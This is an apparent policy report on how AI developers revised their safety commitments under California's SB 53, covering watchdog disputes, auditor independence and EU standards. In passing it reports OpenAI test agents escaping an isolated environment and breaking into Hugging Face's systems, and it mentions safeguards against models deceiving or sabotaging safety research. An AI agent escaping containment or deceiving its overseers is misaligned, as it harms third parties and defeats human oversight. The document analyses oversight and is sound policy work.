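Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the same 12 developers' policies that could still be found. Seven developers had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu traced 12 of their revisions promise by promise and counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what the promise covered, what triggered it, how strongly it bound the company, or what happened when a model crossed a threshold.

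Three quarters of the material changes to existing promises weakened them, removed them, or moved them to another document. The developers also added 173 new promises. The table, compiled from Zhu's figures, divides the revisions at 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect.

| | Six revisions before 2026 | Six revisions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes to existing promises | 144 | 162 |
| Share that weakened, removed or moved a promise | 78% | 72% |
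| New promises | 52 | 121 |

Developers were already weakening promises at about the same rate before 2026, so the law can't be the main cause of the weakening. The increase in new promises is weaker evidence of crowding in than it looks, because Meta alone accounts for 57 of the 121 new promises. Some of the others may only cover topics that SB 53 or the EU code requires, which would make them compliance rather than voluntary effort.

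Microsoft is the clearest example of a company retreating to the legal minimum. Its policy used to promise a discussion of possible improvements every six months. In February 2026, Microsoft changed the interval to at least every 12 months, which is what both SB 53 and the EU code require. It explained in its changelog that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". India's leading corporate givers followed the same pattern, though reviewing a policy less often is a fairly small loss.

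Other changes made promises harder to check. Until June 2026, xAI's policy said it would accept a model for deployment if its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK was below 50%. The new version replaced this number with a general requirement that risks be acceptable. That fits the incentive to be vague, but Google DeepMind made a similar change in September 2025, before SB 53 was in force. Its policy had given a doubling in the pace of AI progress as an example of acceleration that would cross one of its danger thresholds, and the new version dropped the example.

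Zhu also examined whether the developers' own announcements and changelogs disclosed the changes. Eight of the revisions came with an announcement or changelog. These documents fully identified 36% of the material changes (a category that includes new promises), identified only the general area of another 34%, and didn't mention the remaining 30%.

Developers failed to fully identify 70% of the changes that weakened a promise, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. But they entirely left out 33% of the weakening changes and 30% of the strengthening ones. They usually mentioned the area in which they had weakened a promise, but were less likely to say that the promise had become weaker.

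Developers' accounts of their revisions didn't visibly improve under SB 53's requirement to justify changes. The share of changes not fully identified was 60% in the three accounts from before 2026 and 67% in the five since, although these are too few revisions to establish a trend. xAI published no account of any of its revisions. Zhu counted 44 material changes in its June 2026 revision. If these amount to a material modification under SB 53, the act required xAI to publish a justification within 30 days, though Zhu doesn't allege a breach.

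The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. They exclude five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a marked-up copy showing every change. Counting by policy section instead of by individual promise reduces the share not fully identified from 64% to 49%. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the coding, even though the study includes Anthropic, and no other person coded the promises independently. The models' coding often differed from Zhu's on whether an account had fully or only partly identified a change, but matched it much more closely on which promises had become weaker.

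Zhu proposes that laws require developers to list every material change to their safety policies and say whether each one strengthens or weakens the policy. This would make it harder for a developer to quietly delete a promise before breaking it. It might also discourage companies from making ambitious promises, because they would have to announce if they later weakened them.

### Anthropic's two documents

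Anthropic has had a public Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. In December 2025, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. The company said the older policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond what the law requires. It also argued that SB 53 would prevent developers from quietly abandoning their safety practices as competition increased.

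On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its voluntary safety policy, which dropped the previous version's unconditional promise to pause training a sufficiently capable model until it had put stricter security measures in place. Under the new version, Anthropic promises a delay only if it is ahead, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, and still believes its lead is significant.

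Anthropic said it wanted to change the policy before its models reached higher levels of risk. It would now make commitments that were difficult but achievable for one company and describe separately what it thought the whole industry should do. The race model of Han and colleagues offers some support for this reasoning, because in the model a careful team usually loses to a reckless one.

But a pause that depends on being ahead is least likely to happen in a close race, when companies are most tempted to skip precautions. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry's standards decline together. Zhu criticises Anthropic's explanation of the revision, which ran to about 14,000 words but omitted 27 of the 86 material changes. One of the omitted changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger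 safeguards.

There are at least three ways to explain why Anthropic dropped the promise:

- **Competition.** This is closest to Anthropic's own account. OpenAI had already allowed itself in April 2025 to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones, and Google DeepMind added a similar provision that September.
- **More capable models.** A promise to pause costs little while the models are far from the threshold. As they approach it, q in the formula rises, and the promise becomes more expensive even if neither the law nor the competition has changed.
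- **The new law.** SB 53 doesn't require a pause, so Anthropic could drop the promise and remain above the legal minimum. The law may also have made such promises riskier to keep in writing.

The timing fits the third explanation, since the revision came eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. But Anthropic had already reduced the legal risk of making ambitious promises in the voluntary document by separating the two, so legal risk gave it less reason to weaken that document. It had also begun to retreat in October 2024, before SB 53 existed, when it replaced a broader promise to pause with one to act promptly to reduce risk. Its changelog didn't mention this change.

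The separation may not fully protect Anthropic. SB 53 defines a safety policy as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which seems to describe the voluntary policy too. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer says about managing those risks. The legal explanation is therefore weaker than the other two, but it can't be ruled out.

In practice, the binding document has followed the voluntary one. Anthropic revised its compliance framework three times between March and July 2026, and in the last two changelog entries it gives changes to the voluntary policy as part of the reason. The three earlier versions are no longer on the site where Anthropic publishes the framework, so outsiders can't check what changed.

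At least one set of promises, however, became less detailed. Anthropic's voluntary policy used to contain detailed plans for security audits, including independent checks by expert testers. Version 3.0 left them out, and the compliance framework says more generally that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. The promise is now easier to enforce in principle because SB 53 covers it, but its general wording also makes it harder to break.

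### An alleged breach and the role of watchdogs

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own policy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking California's SB 53. The group said that OpenAI's policy required extra safeguards at that risk level to stop a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

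OpenAI replied that it had complied. It admitted that the policy's wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It believed the model lacked this ability, although it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the policy didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release.

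The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it doesn't appear to have announced a finding since. If it sued, the good-faith exemption might protect OpenAI's statements that it had complied, but it wouldn't protect the release itself if a court read the policy as the Midas Project does. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, other developers might conclude that they can narrow a promise by publishing an interpretation on release day, without formally revising the policy or justifying the change.

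The Midas Project was able to make this accusation by comparing OpenAI's policy with the safety report. OpenAI had published both kinds of document before SB 53 required them, so in this case the law mainly made a mismatch punishable. The law also gives watchdogs new material from developers that used to publish less. Zhu notes that the Midas Project already keeps a public log of edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced edits.

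Watchdogs can't sue under SB 53, however, so their findings have legal effect only if the Attorney General acts on them. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported in February that Attorney General Rob Bonta was setting up an AI accountability programme, which could help his office follow up such complaints. Watchdogs also can't read everything, because developers may remove passages to protect trade secrets or security. Developers must generally explain the kind of information they removed and keep the full text for five years.

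Criticising developers can also lead to burdensome legal demands. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* describes OpenAI's earlier demand for all communications between the Midas Project and journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. Tyler Johnston, the watchdog's founder, suspected that the company wanted to overwhelm the group with paperwork while regulators considered OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company.

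### Deception law as a second route

SB 53 leaves other laws in force, including older laws against deceiving the public. The deception laws apply to voluntary promises as well as required ones, so a developer can't avoid them by keeping an ambitious promise out of its compliance document.

California used this route on 16 November 2026, when Bonta sued OpenAI over an incident in July. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. The state also alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had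 escaped before, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

Reports on California's lawsuit against OpenAI describe claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, but don't mention a claim under SB 53. The older laws may offer more remedies, since SB 53 provides only a civil penalty when a developer breaks its safety policy. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. An order to secure its testing would bind OpenAI even if the company revised its safety policy.

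The state is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). At that rate, 400 violations would equal SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. If a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, the total could be far larger than any penalty SB 53 is likely to produce.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that the company has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court had not decided the case by December 2026, so it is too early to know whether a general assurance about safety is specific enough to count as deceptive.

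States without their own AI safety law can also use deception law. In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts, none of them from California, New York or Illinois, told OpenAI that it may have violated consumer-protection laws. The Florida Attorney General, one of the 15, has also sued OpenAI and wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. That suit isn't known to concern OpenAI's safety policy, but personal liability would give managers a much stronger reason to keep safety promises than a fine on the company would.

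Deception law gives companies the same incentive to promise less. It also doesn't require them to publish a safety policy, so a developer subject only to deception law could protect itself by saying nothing. SB 53 removes that option for large developers by requiring them to address certain topics.

The 15 attorneys general also told OpenAI to stop internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced cyberattacks until it can show that it runs them safely. Developers can use such tests to find out whether a model is dangerous. The demand would make the public safer if OpenAI responded by making the tests more secure, but it could also lead OpenAI or other developers to run fewer of them to avoid being sued.

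## Safety testing and audits when the law requires outsiders

SB 53 makes large developers publish how they use outside testers, but lets them decide how much outside testing to have. Illinois will be the first state to require outside auditors, starting in 2028, but they will only have to check compliance, not test whether a model is dangerous.

### Testing by agreement

A developer's own staff can test a model repeatedly during training and can use versions without safeguards, which outsiders seldom get. But the company also decides when testing ends. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given testers only days with some new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. No law required the tests, so pressure to release quickly can reduce voluntary testing even when regulation isn't a cause.

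Some outside evaluators charge developers for their work. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it free model access and computing credits. Both kinds of evaluator need the developer's cooperation. METR said it had only "limited access" in a 2024 evaluation (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*).

Governments also test models by agreement with developers. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US institute now called CAISI test their major models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute has similar arrangements. Neither institute can block a release, but their work has led to fixes. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could have combined to take over a user's session. The company fixed them within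 one business day.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed third-party evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could follow a model through training and examine systems that the company uses only internally, which is impossible for evaluators who receive a nearly finished model shortly before release. Both commitments are voluntary, however, so either company can end its arrangement whenever it wants.

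Six days after Amodei's essay, California's governor ordered officials and outside experts to consider making embedded evaluators compulsory, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). If that becomes law, a company promise will have become a legal duty much faster than earlier ones did.

### What Illinois and California have enacted

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the yearly audits that Illinois's SB 315 will require. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, explains any material deviations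 and assesses the developer's internal controls.

Suppose a developer's policy is to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to pause the release if the model scores above 60%. The auditor would check that the test took place, that the right managers saw the result and that the company paused the release if necessary. The auditor wouldn't have to repeat the test or decide whether 60% was a sensible limit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) expects audits to go further and verify that safeguards work. An ambitious auditor might do that, but the report's required contents mostly concern compliance and management.

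The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It also sends the redacted copy to the state. A developer that fails to obtain an audit faces the act's usual penalties.

California has done almost the reverse. It regulates auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026:

- **AB 1405** creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with California's AI laws without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes rules against auditing a company while negotiating for a job there, and against financial or business ties that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence.
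- **SB 813** creates a higher, optional status, the independent verification organisation, for auditors that show expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets the assessed company pay them at market rates, again without tying payment to results.

The governor's September order brought some deadlines forward. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that the state must publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 and open the register later that year or sooner.

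An early draft of SB 813 gave developers a much stronger incentive to seek outside review than the final law does. Under that draft, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, and the person suing would have had to prove otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

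Legislators also removed a feature that might have encouraged developers to exceed the legal minimum. A California State Assembly analysis describes a draft with two sets of standards, one for compliance with the law and an advanced one for systems that substantially exceeded it. A careful developer could have used the advanced standard to stand out from rivals that merely complied. India's leading corporate givers had no similar way to stand out after the 2% rule. Amendments on 24 August dropped both sets of standards and the commission that would have written them. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the change but still called a Californian system for verification organisations premature.

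On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations that would go much further, requiring independent testing during training, development and deployment under baseline standards set by the state (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would also license auditors and consider assigning them to developers. None of this is law. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and the details may then change as much as SB 813's did.

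In Europe, the Code of Practice already calls for independent outside evaluation of the most capable models. A signatory can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator. The second exception matters because qualified evaluators are scarce.

### Demand and access

A legal duty to hire outside auditors creates customers for them and gives them access they might not get by asking. In Illinois, a developer must show its auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. The developer can still ban note-taking and make the auditor read sensitive papers on its premises. This access should make it clearly easier to check whether a company kept its promises. It is less useful to an evaluator who wants to spend weeks experimenting with a model, because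 the Illinois act doesn't mention access to the model itself.

The audit may still protect voluntary testing indirectly. If a developer's policy promises two months of outside testing for each model, an auditor will notice when the evaluator got only two weeks. The developer then has to keep the promise, explain the deviation in a public report or rewrite the policy. Developers can avoid this by promising less, as they can with SB 53's penalties.

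California's laws create demand for audits less directly. A developer may buy an audit because it could help in a lawsuit or because investors ask for one. Mondaq advises investors to ask further questions when a developer has no audit record. But Cooley warns that audit reports can become evidence in litigation and that regulators may use them to find a company's weaknesses. A company that wants frank criticism may therefore hire a separate adviser through its lawyers to keep the findings confidential, and give the official auditor a narrower task.

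Illinois will create a small market for audits. CSIS's count of three models above the computing threshold in May 2026 probably missed some, but even ten large developers would mean only ten compulsory audits a year. A specialist firm with three of those clients would lose a third of its audit business if one left.

### A limited supply of experts

Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first. Financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the act demands. Illinois legislators were more confident. In CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, points to a growing number of small specialist firms and to international accounting firms that could do the work. But legislators delayed the requirement from 2027 to 2028.

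If experts are scarce, compulsory audits could take them away from research that looks for new dangers. Suppose 100 people can do both kinds of work, and 80 of them do exploratory research. If audits need 30 people and only the 20 others are free, 10 researchers have to switch. Exploratory work then falls by an eighth, even though total outside scrutiny has risen. The shortage might last only a few years, since higher pay would lead more people to train for the work, but AI changes a lot in that time.

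The loss is smaller if other people can do the audits. Accountants and cybersecurity auditors could do much of this work with help from a few AI specialists. For example, they could check whether managers approved a risk assessment, which doesn't require knowing how to find new ways to make a model deceive its developer. Large accounting firms carried out many of the first yearly independent audits that Europe's Digital Services Act requires of the largest online platforms. AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its requirements, which makes it easier for them to enter the market.

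California's November proposals would put more strain on the supply of testers. Independent testing at every stage of a model's development would require the people who now do exploratory work, and for longer. The public would also learn more about the model than from an Illinois audit. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. If the state required independent testing before then, developers might comply with weak tests from inexperienced firms.

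SB 813 directs the state to accept existing audits that meet substantially similar requirements, which should save experts from examining the same controls twice.

No study has measured how many AI evaluators have moved into compliance work. The first Illinois audits are more than a year away, but developers and auditors may start hiring before then.

### The Gujarat experiment

An auditor that depends on the company it audits may report what the company wants. The best evidence of this, and of how to prevent it, comes from an experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

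Gujarat required many polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution and sent the results to the state regulator. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a new system on about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, chosen at random. The rest stayed under the old system.

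Under the new system, the regulator assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers measured the same pollutants again at a random sample of factories, and the auditors knew that this could happen. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the fine dust in smoke. The re-checks showed that the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which would be unlikely if they had reported honestly. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of audit readings under the old system falsely showed compliance.

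Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. Poor equipment or training can't explain that difference, because the same firm would have had the same weaknesses under both systems.

Factories also polluted less when their auditors reported accurately. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the normal differences between factories. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its severe penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violations. Better reports might have achieved little without a regulator prepared to act on them.

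Random assignment of factories makes the overall result unusually strong. But because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the central fund, for example, couldn't count on the same improvement.

### Credit ratings with legal force

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and the borrower usually chooses and pays the agency. In 1975, US regulators began to let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from officially recognised agencies. Other rules later relied on the same agencies, so a good rating became valuable even to a buyer who didn't believe it.

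Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan measured this value by studying the Canadian rating agency DBRS, which gained official recognition in 2003. Investors could already read its ratings, so recognition gave them no new information about borrowers. Yet interest costs fell for companies that DBRS had rated higher than other agencies had, by about 0.39 percentage points for each step of difference on the rating scale.

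Giving ratings legal force may have made them less accurate. Patrick Behr, Kisgen and Jérôme Taillard compared companies that received the same Moody's rating before and after the 1975 rule. Those rated afterwards were more likely to default or suffer other credit problems, which suggests that the agency had become more generous. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. A collapse in house prices that few people had predicted explains part of that figure, but the banks that created these securities were also large, repeat customers of Moody's.

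Who pays seems to matter separately. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors for corporate ratings until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds during those years. The gap disappeared once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too.

Other studies found that rating agencies protected their reputations. Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison found no evidence that agencies delayed downgrades to please important clients. Ramin Baghai, Henri Servaes and Ane Tamayo found that agencies became stricter with corporate borrowers between 1985 and 2009, when ratings already had legal force. A company with the same finances would have received a rating about three steps lower in 2009 than in 1985.

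These results suggest that legal force and payment by the rated company don't inevitably corrupt ratings. Agencies rated thousands of ordinary companies, and investors could compare those ratings with a long record of defaults. Mortgage securities were newer and more complicated, and fewer issuers paid to have them rated. AI audits will resemble mortgage ratings more closely in all these respects.

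More competition among auditors might not help either. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third credit rating agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two established agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less well. If a developer can choose among ten auditors instead of two, it can more easily find a lenient one.

### How the American designs compare

Illinois and California both forbid paying auditors a fee that depends on the result, which is the crudest way to pressure them. Factories in Gujarat could influence their auditors without such a fee, by hiring someone else the next year.

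| | Gujarat's reform | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | California's November proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | No | Yes |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The regulator, at random | The developer | The developer | Possibly the state |
| Who pays? | A central fund | The developer | The developer | AI companies |
| What checks the auditor? | Random repeat measurements and pay for accuracy | Publication of a redacted report | State investigations and removal from the register | A licence that the state can revoke |

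The incentive to be lenient is easy to express. An auditor that cares only about money will report honestly if

d × L > r × V

where d is the chance that somebody discovers a false report, L is what the auditor would then lose, r is the chance that an honest but critical report costs it the client, and V is the value of the client's future business.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's business is worth $4 million to its auditor, and that the developer has a 50% chance of leaving after a critical report. Honesty then costs the auditor an average of $2 million. If a false report would cost it $10 million but has only a 10% chance of being discovered, lying costs an average of $1 million, so the auditor lies. Random assignment brings the chance of losing the developer over a critical report close to zero, because the developer can't choose whether to keep the auditor. Even if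 the developer could still choose, re-checks that raised the chance of discovery to 30% would make lying cost $3 million, more than honesty. California's register gives auditors something valuable to lose, but this will deter few of them if the state rarely discovers bad work.

Changing who pays AI evaluators would not be enough to make them independent. METR doesn't charge developers, yet its employee Rif Saurous told California's Senate that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that the companies will keep working with them. Evaluators can depend on a company for access as much as for money, so this pressure would weaken if the state assigned evaluators and the developer had to admit them. Embedded evaluators would need this protection even more, since they work alongside the company's staff every day.

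Repeat measurements will be harder than in Gujarat, where a second engineer could measure the same chimney, because two competent auditors may disagree about whether a company "substantially complied" with a vague policy. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the Illinois audits for a similar reason, arguing that without national standards auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements. The standards that auditors apply will therefore affect how well others can check their honesty.

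Parts of an audit are still easy to repeat. A second team could check whether the developer ran a test on the date and model version it claimed, or rerun a random sample of the tests. It might get a different score because it was better at drawing out the model's abilities, so a single difference wouldn't prove dishonesty. If one auditor's scores were regularly lower than every other team's, the regulator would have good reason to investigate. CAISI already has access to models from the leading developers and could run such checks, although neither state's law gives it that role.

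Gujarat's random assignment also needs adjustment for a market with few auditors. An assigned firm might be lenient in the hope of selling the developer other services later. AB 1405 addresses some of this by forbidding auditors to evaluate their own earlier work. Earlier drafts would also have stopped an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bans only seeking or accepting one during the audit.

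### Researchers who test without permission

Independent researchers can also test an AI product without an invitation. They usually have no access to unreleased models or internal documents, but the company doesn't choose or pay them, which can make them useful critics. They may also try unusual attacks that a commissioned evaluator wouldn't have time for.

An AI company can close independent researchers' accounts or threaten to sue them. Many developers' terms of service forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which safety researchers may need to do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study that helped shape SB 53, found that companies "disincentivize safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers", as quoted in Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. The study supported a safe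 harbour, a rule that protects researchers who meet stated conditions.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and responsibly report what they find. They also asked developers not to suspend these researchers' accounts, because a researcher who has lost access can't continue even if nobody sues.

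SB 53 contains neither protection. Its whistleblower rules cover certain employees of the developer, and its good-faith exemption protects what developers say about their own risks. Illinois adopted the same exemption. SB 813 and AB 1405 concern auditors who work for a client, so they don't help uninvited researchers either.

Older US laws give researchers partial protection. In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it's unclear how far it covers research on topics such as a model's racial bias. In 2024, the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the platforms' control over accounts, which an exemption from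 copyright law wouldn't change.

The EU's Code of Practice goes further. Its signatories agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release and not to retaliate against them for their findings. The evaluators must follow rules such as those on user privacy and responsible disclosure. But the commitment seems to protect mainly evaluators the company has accepted, so the company keeps some control over who its critics are.

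A law could prohibit companies from banning good-faith researchers, but to the company, someone testing whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent looks much like someone who wants to make one. Researchers could register beforehand so that the company can tell them apart. If the company ran the register, it could exclude its harshest critics, so a university or public body would be a better choice. Registration would still slow a researcher who had just found a flaw by accident and who would need protection for reporting it.

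## Who writes the standards when the law refers to them

Auditors and evaluators need agreed standards for good safety work to judge a developer against, and private committees write most of them. Lawmakers can give a private standard legal effect, as the EU does, or reward companies for following one, as Texas does. They can also have a public body write the standards instead, as the US Congress did for auditing in 2002.

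Writing standards is voluntary safety work. Standards bodies generally don't pay the experts on their committees, so an expert's employer must value the standard enough to give up the expert's time. Employers value a standard more when it has legal effect, so more of them should take part, but they also have more to argue about.

### From a request to legal effect

Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only essential requirements and left the technical details to harmonised standards. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described how this works for AI:

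1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular parts of the AI Act. It did so in 2023 and sent an amended request in 2025.
2. A joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Commission officials attend as observers, but they can't vote and don't write the text.
3. Each draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment. National standards bodies then normally hold a formal vote.
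4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. From then on, authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the requirements it covers.

A company may comply without following the standard, but it has to show the authorities that its own method is good enough. The European Parliament and member states can object to a published standard, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the standard's legal effect.

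JTC 21 began work in 2021. By 2026 it had published 18 standards and was developing 35 more, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Only one, EN 18286, had legal effect under the AI Act at the start of December 2026. It sets out how a company should organise, control and document its development of high-risk AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that companies following it are presumed to comply with the Act's article on quality management.

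Other important standards are still drafts, including CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity and *prEN 18229-1* on logging, the automatic recording of what an AI system does.

| Standard | Start of public enquiry | Publication | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Late 2025 | July 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | May 2026 | Not yet | Not yet |
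| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | May 2026 | Forecast for January 2027 | Not yet |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | May 2026 | Forecast for May 2027 | Not yet |

The cybersecurity draft reached its enquiry eight months late and the logging draft more than 15 months late. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed they were, how they fitted together and what they covered.

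CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures the standards bodies took in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that passed its enquiry would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. The bodies aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, but the logging standard will miss that target by several months.

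The Commission could have written its own technical rules, which the AI Act calls common specifications. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. It preferred to fill the gaps with guidance.

### How late standards postponed the law

The AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect six days before that deadline, on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI safety components in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the delay is meant to give time to put the necessary standards and other support in place.

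Late standards were only one cause of the postponement. According to the preamble to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), member states were also slow to set up the authorities and procedures that would check compliance, and both delays made the burden on companies heavier than expected. Businesses were also lobbying for simpler rules, so legislators might have postponed some duties even if JTC 21 had finished on time.

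The new dates still leave companies little time. EN 18286 took legal effect about three months after it was adopted, according to dates from Digital Policy Alert. If the logging standard appears in May 2027 and takes as long, companies will have about three months to apply it before the first high-risk duties begin.

Tying a law to private standards can give companies a reason to delay those standards. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties start only after it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, with fixed dates as a backstop. Under that proposal, a company that disliked the duties could have gained time by slowing the committee's work. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. This weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because companies have seen that late standards can help get the duties postponed. There is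 no public evidence that anyone in JTC 21 stalled on purpose, and committees that work by consensus are often slow anyway.

The postponement may also discourage companies from preparing early for the next deadline, because those that prepared for August 2026 have paid for controls that their rivals can put off for another 16 months.

### A code in place of a standard

The duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk began in August 2025, before there was a harmonised standard for meeting them. The AI Act provides for this gap by letting developers rely on a code of practice until a standard exists. Following the code helps a developer demonstrate compliance, but it doesn't create a presumption of conformity, as following a harmonised standard would.

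The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of the Code of Practice differently from the work in JTC 21, appointing independent experts, many of them academics, to chair the working groups and write the text. Almost 1,000 people and organisations took part, including developers, researchers and civil society groups. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. They published the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before developers' duties began. The whole process still took less than a year.

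The independent chairs could settle disagreements that a consensus committee might have argued over for years. Developers still had more access than most participants because they attended separate workshops with the chairs. Campaigners complained that this let the largest companies weaken the text. The developers could reply that they were the ones who would have to implement it.

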